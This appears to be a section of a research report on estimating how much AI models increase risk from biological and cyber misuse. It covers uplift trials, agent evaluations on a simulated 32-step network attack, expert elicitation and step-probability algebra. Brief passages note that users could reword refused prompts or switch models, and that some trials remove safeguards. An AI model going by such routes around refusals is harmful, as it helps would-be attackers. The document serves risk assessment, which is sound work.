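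In the study, 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, according to an AI model that read and labelled their written comments. This is weaker evidence about safeguards than the paper's abstract and Scale AI's summary suggest, as both say that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty. People who wrote nothing about safeguards may never have met a refusal, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. The labels are also noisy, since they record a refusal by an AI model for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no access to one.

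### When AI does better without the person

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tasks to AI models without a human user. The best model alone did better than novices with AI on most of the task sets that had results for both.

| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
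| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

A novice who copied a model's answer to every question would score about as well as the model. Participants who scored lower must have asked the wrong thing, chosen the wrong model or rejected correct answers. If a model is right half the time, a novice who rejects half of its correct answers and corrects none of its wrong ones will score 25%.

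Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with AI tried to check its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation. Deferring makes sense only when the model is better than the person, which a novice can't easily judge.

The comparison with the *best* model is also a little unfair to the novices, because they had to choose a model before researchers had marked the answers and learned which was best. For someone who picks a model at random, the average model is a better comparison.

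Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the clearest case in which people seemed to improve on AI alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that participants had up to four hours per question and could search the web. After a few of them discovered that the questions were posted in full online, the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early. Novices with AI also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A human user could have reworded the request or switched to another model.

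A trial with novices measures the uplift they get from a model with their present habits. If the AI alone does much better than novices using it, people could gain a lot by learning to trust it more, and measured uplift could rise without a new model.

For tasks that end in a written answer, it makes sense to report separate scores for people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. Comparing AI alone with people without AI is a better guide to what a practised user could achieve than comparing people with and without AI. This doesn't apply to laboratory work, where someone still has to follow the answer at the bench. The AI-alone score is also by far the easiest to obtain, since it needs no participants, and developers can measure it for every model.

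### Grading plans that nobody carries out

Writing a plan is closer to the real activity than answering an exam question. In Anthropic's acquisition trials, participants write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, which nobody carries out, and graders mark it against a list of necessary elements.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a trial with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was about 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

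In a group of nine, one unusually able person who scores 90% instead of 25% raises the average by seven points. That can't easily explain a gap of 38 points, but it makes the ratio unstable. If the internet group had scored 32%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.0. With a comparison group at 25%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 4, so if a company set its threshold at a fivefold uplift, no result could reach it.

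A plan can score 63% and still contain one mistake that would make it fail, so the score is not the plan's chance of success. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that, in an earlier trial, even the best plan written with AI contained critical mistakes of this kind. Reporting the number of fatal errors beside the score is more useful than reporting the score alone, because a model that helps remove the last fatal error may add only a few marks.

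Later trials tested specialists instead of novices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that, on a task about reconstructing a virus, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers a trial with 33 such specialists. The average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, and none of the plans was fully viable.

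The ratio in the 2026 trial is 1.7, lower than the 2.5 for Opus 4 a year before, although the newer model is much more capable. The lower ratio is not evidence that uplift has fallen, because the participants were more skilled, the task was different and the comparison group started from a higher score. To track uplift over time, a company would have to use the same task, marking scheme and type of participant each time.

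One of the first large planning studies, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), asked 36 people, in teams of three, to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those of the internet-only teams, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each team produced one plan, so the study had only twelve independent results and could have detected only a very large effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

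OpenAI ran a study in the same year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the AI group a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. On a ten-point scale, the accuracy of the answers rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. These differences weren't significant either. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but they do show that the choice of model affects what a trial measures. A trial with the public model measures uplift from the product as sold, while one with safeguards removed measures what someone could get by defeating them or stealing the model.

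Graders may also work out from a plan's style whether its writer had AI, even if they aren't told. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants' free-text responses averaged 92 words with AI and 41 without, and the responses with AI had more numbered lists. A grader who likes long, orderly answers would give such plans extra marks for style. A marking scheme that awards points only for specific, checkable content helps more than hiding the participant's group from graders.

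### Hacking with AI help and by AI alone

Controlled trials of people hacking with and without AI are scarce. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested 62 of the company's employees, about half of them experts in attacking computer systems. Novices completed 22% more stages of a hacking exercise with the model Llama 3 than without it, and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither change was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first and with it afterwards, so the design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. Randomly choosing who started with AI would have been a simple way to separate them.

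More recent work has mostly compared AI with people instead of testing them together. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent found nine valid weaknesses and finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This shows that an agent can replace much of a professional's skill in one part of an attack, but not how many more weaknesses a professional would find with the agent's help.

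The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practice attacks. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In an evaluation published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Shortly afterwards, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts.

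An average number of steps doesn't show how often an agent takes over the network, which is the result that matters most. Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps in its seven failed attempts, calculated from the institute's figures. An agent that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview had across all ten attempts, but would never take over the network. The completion rates are also imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three successes and two is almost no evidence of which model is better.

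The range also has no active defenders to watch the network, block accounts or disconnect machines, so the agent can set off alarms without consequence. Suppose real defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps without being stopped would be 19%, and a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. A more careful agent might be harder to notice, but the agent has no reason to be careful in this exercise. The designers also make sure there is a route to full control, which a real company's network may not have.

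Such a test measures only how often attackers succeed with AI. To calculate uplift, an evaluator also needs to know how often the same attackers would succeed without the agent. The 20-hour estimate covers how long an expert would need but not how likely the expert is to finish, and a novice might never finish. If novices have almost no chance on their own, the agent's completion rate is close to their uplift on the range, provided they can set up and run the agent. For experts, the difference could be small or even negative, and the main gain may be that they can run many attacks at once.

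### When nobody works without AI

The comparison group is becoming hard to recruit. METR (2026) reports that in a new trial of software development, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to decline, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. For example, if half of all developers work 1.2 times as fast with AI and half work twice as fast, the average is 1.6. If four-fifths of the faster half decline, the average among those who remain is 1.33, even with perfectly random assignment.

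METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. It could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once, because they split their attention among several tasks in the same hour.

There may also be a bias in the other direction. People who have worked with AI for two years may be out of practice at working without it. If a trial takes the AI away, they may temporarily do worse than people who never had it, which would make the effect of AI look too large. Both problems will affect trials of dangerous activities as soon as the participants, such as professional hackers, use AI every day.

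One option is to estimate the missing baseline. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of tasks for which someone estimates how long a person would have needed without AI in 2022. Engineers then do the tasks with the newest tools. The post estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. However, any error in the estimated time without AI changes the calculated speed-up in the same proportion. For example, if a task takes four hours with AI and an estimated 80 hours without it, the calculated speed-up is 20 times. If the task would actually have taken 50 hours without AI, the true speed-up is 12.5 times.

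Surveys are even cheaper. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. Its trial from early 2025 is another reason for doubt, because experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

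An experiment can use random assignment to compare two AI models, with no group working without AI. METR's November pilot used this design and found a speed-up of 1.8 times from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. METR published the pilot as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its main studies.

The recorded time included only active human work. A model that can work longer without supervision will therefore appear faster, even if the task is finished no sooner. This measure is appropriate if human attention limits an attacker, but not if the attacker has to finish before a weakness is repaired.

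The pilot measures the step from one model to the next. For the same task and the same standard of result, the whole effect of AI is a product:

time without AI ÷ time with new model = (time without AI ÷ time with old model) × (time with old model ÷ time with new model)

The pilot gives an estimate of 1.8 for the last term but none for the one before it. If the older model made people three times as fast, the whole speed-up is 5.4. If the older model slowed people down, so that a six-hour task without AI took eight hours with the model, the whole speed-up is only 1.35.

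Researchers could start with an early trial that still had a group without AI, compare each later generation of models with the one before it, and multiply the results. Errors would compound, so three results that were each 20% too high would give a product 73% too high. The method also fails when a task becomes so easy for new models that nobody can measure an improvement, or when the older model is no longer available.

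A fixed task raises another difficulty, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on *old tasks*, which people did before they had AI, from the speed-up on *new tasks*, which they choose now that they have it. METR expects the gain in the value of their work to lie between the two speed-ups.

Suppose a programmer used to spend four hours a day writing code and four on other work, and AI makes only the coding five times as fast. The same work now takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.67. If the programmer still spends four hours on each, the day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI (20 of coding and four of other work), a speed-up of 3. An attacker can also shift toward the work that AI speeds up, for instance from a few carefully prepared targets to hundreds of quick attempts. A trial built around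 the steps that attackers took before AI will miss that change, even if it measures the speed of each step accurately.

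## Expert judgement and the step from test scores to probabilities

A test of an AI system produces a score, but the four-factor formula uses other quantities, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark doesn't give criminals a 60% chance of breaking into a company. Such a benchmark, like the UK institute's cyber range, has solvable tasks and usually no defenders. Real criminals also have skills of their own and might have succeeded without the model. Or they might fail at a step that no task resembles. The score is only a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign from which someone has to estimate a risk factor.

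SaferAI asks experts to estimate how an AI model's test score relates to the probability that a criminal using it succeeds. There are too few records of attacks to work this out by comparing how often criminals succeeded with AI models with different scores.

### Choosing tests and ranking their tasks

SaferAI starts by choosing a benchmark for each risk factor. Murray and colleagues look for one that researchers respect, that resembles the step in question and that the best models are still far from completing. They exclude benchmarks in which another AI model marks the answers, because old and new scores could not be compared if the marker were replaced. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* examined about two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software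 flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, although some of the attacks in SaferAI's risk models depend on deception. The team had to assume that skill at the technical tasks gives some indication of skill at deception. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved 55% to 60%. Once models can solve every task, the benchmark can no longer show which of them is more capable.

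The researchers next ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they used the fastest human team's solve time, which is an imperfect measure because a tedious task can take long without being hard. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, for example by scoring each task separately and by repeatedly picking the easiest one left. The researchers merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives a task points for its position in each list, and compared the result with a human expert's ranking of some of the tasks. They then selected five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard.

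### A curve from scores to probabilities

For each selected task, the experts estimate what the risk factor would be for attackers with full access to an AI model if that task were the hardest one the model could solve. A task counts as the hardest a model can solve if the model succeeds on it more than nine times out of ten, does at least as well on easier tasks and usually fails on harder ones. The experts are supposed to consider everything else such a model could probably do, as well as the skill the task requires.

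Suppose the factor is the chance that a criminal group completes one step of an attack, and the averages of the experts' answers are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Time of the fastest human team | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 20% |
| Task A | 10 minutes | 22% |
| Task B | 40 minutes | 26% |
| Task C | 2 hours | 34% |
| Task D | 5 hours | 46% |

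On a graph with the tasks spaced evenly along the bottom, these points form a curve that rises slowly at first and then more steeply. A new model that reliably solves tasks of up to 80 minutes lies halfway between B and C, so a straight line between those points gives 30%. Its uplift at this step is ten percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.5. The method's main advantage is that the experts don't have to meet again for each new model. But if a model can solve tasks harder than D, someone has to guess how the curve continues.

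The curve also assumes that a model which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which is not always true of real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on Cybench, so SaferAI treated a puzzle called Labyrinth Linguist as the hardest task it could solve. Another model that reached 55% by solving several of the hardest puzzles and failing some easy ones would get the same place on the curve. If the hard puzzles need a skill that attackers lack, this second model could be much more dangerous.

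### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the estimates using the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

Each expert first makes an estimate alone, so that a confident colleague can't pull everyone towards one number. The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons. They don't have to agree, because the purpose is to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way. Each expert then gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

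In this kind of *expert elicitation*, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They state their confidence because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range from 20% to 45% and a confidence of 60%. To compare this with a colleague's 90% range, an analyst could stretch each side by a factor of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives a range from 15% to 52.5%. SaferAI instead fits a smooth probability distribution to the answers.

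### What the experts answered

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the procedure on one step, criminals creating malware to attack a large company. They held a two-hour online workshop, told experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, and asked about five Cybench tasks. Seven experts answered every question. On average, they thought the models of the time raised the chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

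The participants had worked in two separate groups. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the groups' estimates and found an average difference of 16.6 percentage points. That is larger than the uplift of five to ten points that the experts attributed to the models of early 2025, so the workshop is weak evidence that those models gave any uplift.

Some of the disagreement came from the question itself. The organisers excluded two experts' answers after learning that those experts had misread it. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also reports that experts interpret even very narrow questions differently. Making the questions narrower still would only partly help. Murray and colleagues warn that if an analyst splits a step into many small parts, experts may imagine a different route for each part, and the combined estimate may not describe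 any attack that could really happen.

In the later and larger study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten risk factors for a ransomware attack on a small business. Each factor had five tasks, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may only be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while quantities have no such limit.

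The SaferAI team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as one would expect if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One participant gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Averaging over nine people reduces the effect of such an error but doesn't remove it.

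### Language models as simulated experts

One ransomware model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and SaferAI had nine attack scenarios, so it used a language model to simulate the experts. The team gave the language model five invented profiles, such as an analyst who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked it to analyse the benchmark task, make an estimate, look for over- or underconfidence and check whether the result was realistic.

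Murray and colleagues summarise four tests of these simulated experts:

- They could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks from the descriptions, compared with the times of human teams.
- Their estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the hardest task solved.
- Their estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence.
- Their trend and reasoning were close to those of one of two groups of human experts.

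The team also checked whether the simulated experts' estimates were consistent across benchmarks. For AI models with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, the simulated experts estimated the uplift using each score separately. The two estimates never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points.

The simulated experts can give consistent estimates across benchmarks and still be wrong. If the true chance of success is 30%, and they estimate 48% from one benchmark and 50% from the other, their estimates differ by only two points but are 18 and 20 points too high. They could make the same error with both benchmarks because the same language model makes both estimates. Of the four tests, only the comparison with people could reveal such an error, and only if the people were right. Agreeing with one of two human groups is also an easy test to pass when the groups differ as much as those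 in the workshop did.

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, which made the total risk much lower. For some factors, the simulated experts estimated less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although such a model could by definition solve the easier ones too.

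Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the average error on three cyber benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

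When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, most of this skill disappeared, so it depended on what the language models already knew about the agents. Memorised scores probably don't explain the whole result, because two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. But the test only checks predictions of one benchmark score from others. It doesn't check the step from a score to a criminal's chance of success, because there are no known answers to compare those estimates with.

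Simulated panels have less variety than their five profiles suggest. In the study by Lorenz and Fritz, different profiles of the same language model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round, and only 0.5 points apart after seeing a summary of one another's views. Estimates from the same profile on two different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five profiles of one model are closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts. An analyst who wants a realistic range should compare different language models and look at the first-round estimates.

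Repeating a study with simulated experts helps to find badly worded questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the SaferAI ransomware study this way, the estimates of ransom payments came out far too low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and each paying victim pays $550,000. The question was about the amount that a paying victim pays, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and got $165,000. After the question was reworded, the estimates from GPT-5.1 were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. But the researchers found the ambiguity because the simulated answers differed from the human ones, so they would have missed a badly worded question that misled both panels in the same way.

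Evidence on ordinary forecasting is mixed too. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, still modestly outperformed AI on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real events. In July 2026 the test's organisers claimed that AI had matched the superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, replied that on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster had demonstrably beaten the market price supplied with the question. An AI forecaster can therefore do well on those questions by staying close to a good price, but nobody can supply such a price for the chance that a criminal completes one step of an attack.

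### The survey on AI and epidemics

Forecasts about biological risk better show how good human judgement is, because the outcomes of some are already known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

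| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' median estimate was slightly lower for AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus than for AI scoring well on a written test, even though the first is a much more direct sign of danger. The difference is small and may be noise, but the experts still seem to have reacted to AI becoming much more capable in general, without adjusting much for how strong each condition was.

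The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is also not an estimate of uplift. A conditional forecast is what a forecaster would believe after learning that the condition had been met. A forecaster who learns that AI matched the virologists by early 2026 may raise the estimate because they conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected in every field.

The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to meet this condition only after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found in April 2025 that it already met the condition, matching the top team.

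Taken literally, the survey implied that the experts should now put the risk at 1.5%, but there is some evidence that people in the field did not reason this way. When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, after the o3 result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the new question defined the event slightly more broadly. The groups may have differed, but the result is also what one would expect if a capability seems less alarming after it has arrived than it did in a hypothetical question.

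### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The later survey also asked respondents to predict the results of the Active Site trial before anyone outside the trial knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows how many novices they expected to complete all three core tasks.

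| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. Their estimates of the uplift were barely less accurate than the superforecasters' and more accurate than those of the sample as a whole. The virologists' error would have affected a risk model much less if the baseline came from records and experts estimated only the change.

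Chance could explain some of the gap between forecast and result, but the expected rise of 15 points is about twice the upper end of the trial's 95% interval, and even the superforecasters' forecast of eight points is slightly above it. The differences between the three groups of forecasters are less certain, because the groups were small and all predicted the result of one trial.

In the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much AI would help a novice with lab work. Even if they had known the test scores in advance, they could still have got the second prediction wrong. This is a reason for caution about SaferAI's method, which depends on predicting a person's success from a test score.

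After learning the outcome, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In a separate question, the forecasters imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is plausible if novices account for only part of the danger or if most attempts fail for other reasons.

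The estimates in the second survey were also much closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so their estimates could have converged without becoming more accurate.

### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gives each expert the same weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the person running the study knows but the experts don't.

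For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each of the two middle bands and one in the highest.

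To score an expert's calibration, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). D is zero if the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

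An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen limit get no weight. The next table shows three invented experts.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
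| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 65% |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 35% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | almost 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but they contained the true value only half the time instead of 90%. If the three experts' mean estimates of an unknown probability are 20%, 40% and 70%, equal weights give a combined estimate of 43% and Cooke's weights give 27%.

The weights don't always matter this much. Lorenz and Fritz used language models as simulated experts to repeat a 2019 study that had used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, the original study's weighted and equal-weight medians were both about 120 millimetres. The simulated experts' medians were only about 65 millimetres, so using language models instead of people changed the estimate far more than changing the weights did.

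Cooke's method is especially hard to apply to rare catastrophes because they provide few seed questions. If expert C had answered only four questions, with one true answer in each band, the same formula would give a calibration score of 0.25 instead of 0.0001, and the method could hardly distinguish C from B.

Analysts can fill the gap by testing forecasters on related questions, such as trial results or the number of attacks reported in a year. But someone who predicts these well may have no special insight into an event that has never happened. Parry and colleagues similarly picked out the 15 forecasters who had done best on 12 questions with known outcomes. That group's median estimate of the annual outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. It will take a long time to find out which estimate is better, because if the risk is the same every year, a decade without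 an outbreak has a probability of 98% under the lower estimate and 97% under the higher one.

The supply of related questions can at least grow. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of uplift trials in advance, and a co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, found the registered forecasts a very useful reference point. Some existing predictions have not yet been tested. After seeing the 2025 outcome, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

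## Calculating the change in risk from a chain of steps

SaferAI's experts estimate one risk factor at a time, and even a large laboratory trial covers only part of a dangerous activity. An analyst has to combine such results to estimate what they mean for the whole activity. In simple cases this takes only algebra. *Analytical derivation* means using mathematics to obtain a result, or a bound on it, from stated assumptions. A bound can be useful before a trial because it shows the most that AI could change the outcome by helping with a particular step.

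### When every step has to succeed

Suppose an activity fails if any one of its steps fails. The chance of completing it is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing a step for someone who has already passed the steps before it. If three steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 20%, then of 1,000 people who start, 500 pass the first step, 250 also pass the second and 50 finish. P is 5%.

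The product falls quickly as the chain gets longer. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, roughly calculated the chance of completing a laboratory procedure with 14 difficult steps. With a 3% chance of error at each step, a rate he took from surgery, that chance is 65%.

The next table shows three ways in which AI might improve the three-step activity.

| Change | Chance at each step | Chance of finishing | Risk ratio |
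|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50%, 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Every step becomes 1.4 times as likely | 70%, 70%, 28% | 13.7% | 2.7 |
| One 50% step rises to 90% | 90%, 50%, 20% | 9% | 1.8 |
| The 20% step rises to 60% | 50%, 50%, 60% | 15% | 3.0 |

A trial of any single step in the second row would show a ratio of 1.4, which an evaluator might dismiss even though the chance of finishing has nearly tripled. In each of the last two rows, AI raises the success rate of one step by 40 percentage points, but the chance of finishing rises much more when that step is the one where most people fail.

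To find the largest possible effect of improving one step, write P = p × R, where p is the chance at that step and R is the product of all the others. If AI raises p to p′ and leaves R unchanged, then

new P ÷ old P = p′ ÷ p ≤ 1 ÷ p

because p′ can't exceed 1. Perfecting a 50% step can at most double the total, and perfecting the 20% step can at most multiply it by five. Nor can the total ever exceed the chance at the weakest step that AI doesn't improve. Even if AI made both 50% steps certain, only 20% of people would finish.

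This limits what anyone can conclude from tests of planning. If novices already write a workable plan 40% of the time without AI, better plans alone can't multiply the whole activity's success rate by more than 2.5.

The bound holds only if R stays the same, but R may change. A better plan could make later steps easier, which would allow an effect larger than the bound. AI could also help weaker candidates pass an early step, and they would be less likely to pass later ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people pass a step unaided and half of them pass the next one. With AI, another 400 pass the first of these steps, but only a quarter of them pass the next. The chance of passing the next step then falls from 50% to 39%, and the chance of finishing the three-step activity rises to 7% instead of the 9% in the table.

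### When one of several routes is enough

Some activities offer alternatives. If a person tries every route and needs only one to work, the attempt fails only when all the routes fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This formula assumes that failing on one route does not change the chance of failing on another. Two routes with success chances of 5% and 10% then give a 14.5% chance that at least one succeeds.

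AI can therefore exceed the single-step bound by opening a route that avoids the difficult step. Someone with a 5% chance on the original route who gains a new one with a 10% chance, and can try both, is 2.9 times as likely to succeed, though the original steps are no easier. An evaluation that tested AI only on those steps would find no uplift. If the person has time for only one route, AI can still help by identifying the better one, which raises the chance of success from 7.5% for a random pick to 10%.

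By the same formula, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each try. A step that works 20% of the time works at least once in three tries 49% of the time, so it is a much weaker obstacle to someone who can repeat it. Repetition also reduces the risk ratio. Over ten tries at the whole three-step activity, a 5% chance of success becomes 40% and a 13.7% chance becomes 77%, so the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.9.

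The analyst has to know whether a trial's success rate already includes retries. Participants in the Active Site trial could repeat tasks as often as they liked for eight weeks, so applying the formula to their success rates would count many retries twice.

### Savings of time and money

There is a similar limit for time. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, and the steps follow one another, then

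overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Doing half the work ten times as fast leaves 55% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if that half took no time, the speed-up would be only 2 times. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The step that takes the most time may not be the one most likely to fail. A fraudster might spend most of the day writing messages, which rarely goes wrong, and a few minutes on a bank transfer that the bank usually blocks. AI that writes the messages would let the fraudster make many more attempts without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

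The cost-based method of Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) focuses on bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of a cyberattack's resources. According to Murray and colleagues, experts identified these steps in representative attack scenarios. The researchers had built the scenarios from the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's standard division of an attack into stages, and from more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI.

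A 10% threshold is reasonable because eliminating the cost of a step that takes 10% of the budget lets an attacker with a fixed budget make only 1.11 times as many attempts. Making large steps cheaper can increase attempts much more. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with steps of $45,000, $30,000 and $15,000, and two $5,000 steps that can be ignored with little loss. If AI halves the cost of the largest step and cuts the next largest to $10,000, the attack costs $57,500 and the same budget pays for 1.7 times as many attempts.

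But whether a step meets the threshold also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If the analyst split it into 20 steps of 5% each, no step would count as a bottleneck, and the method would miss an AI system that made every step cheaper.

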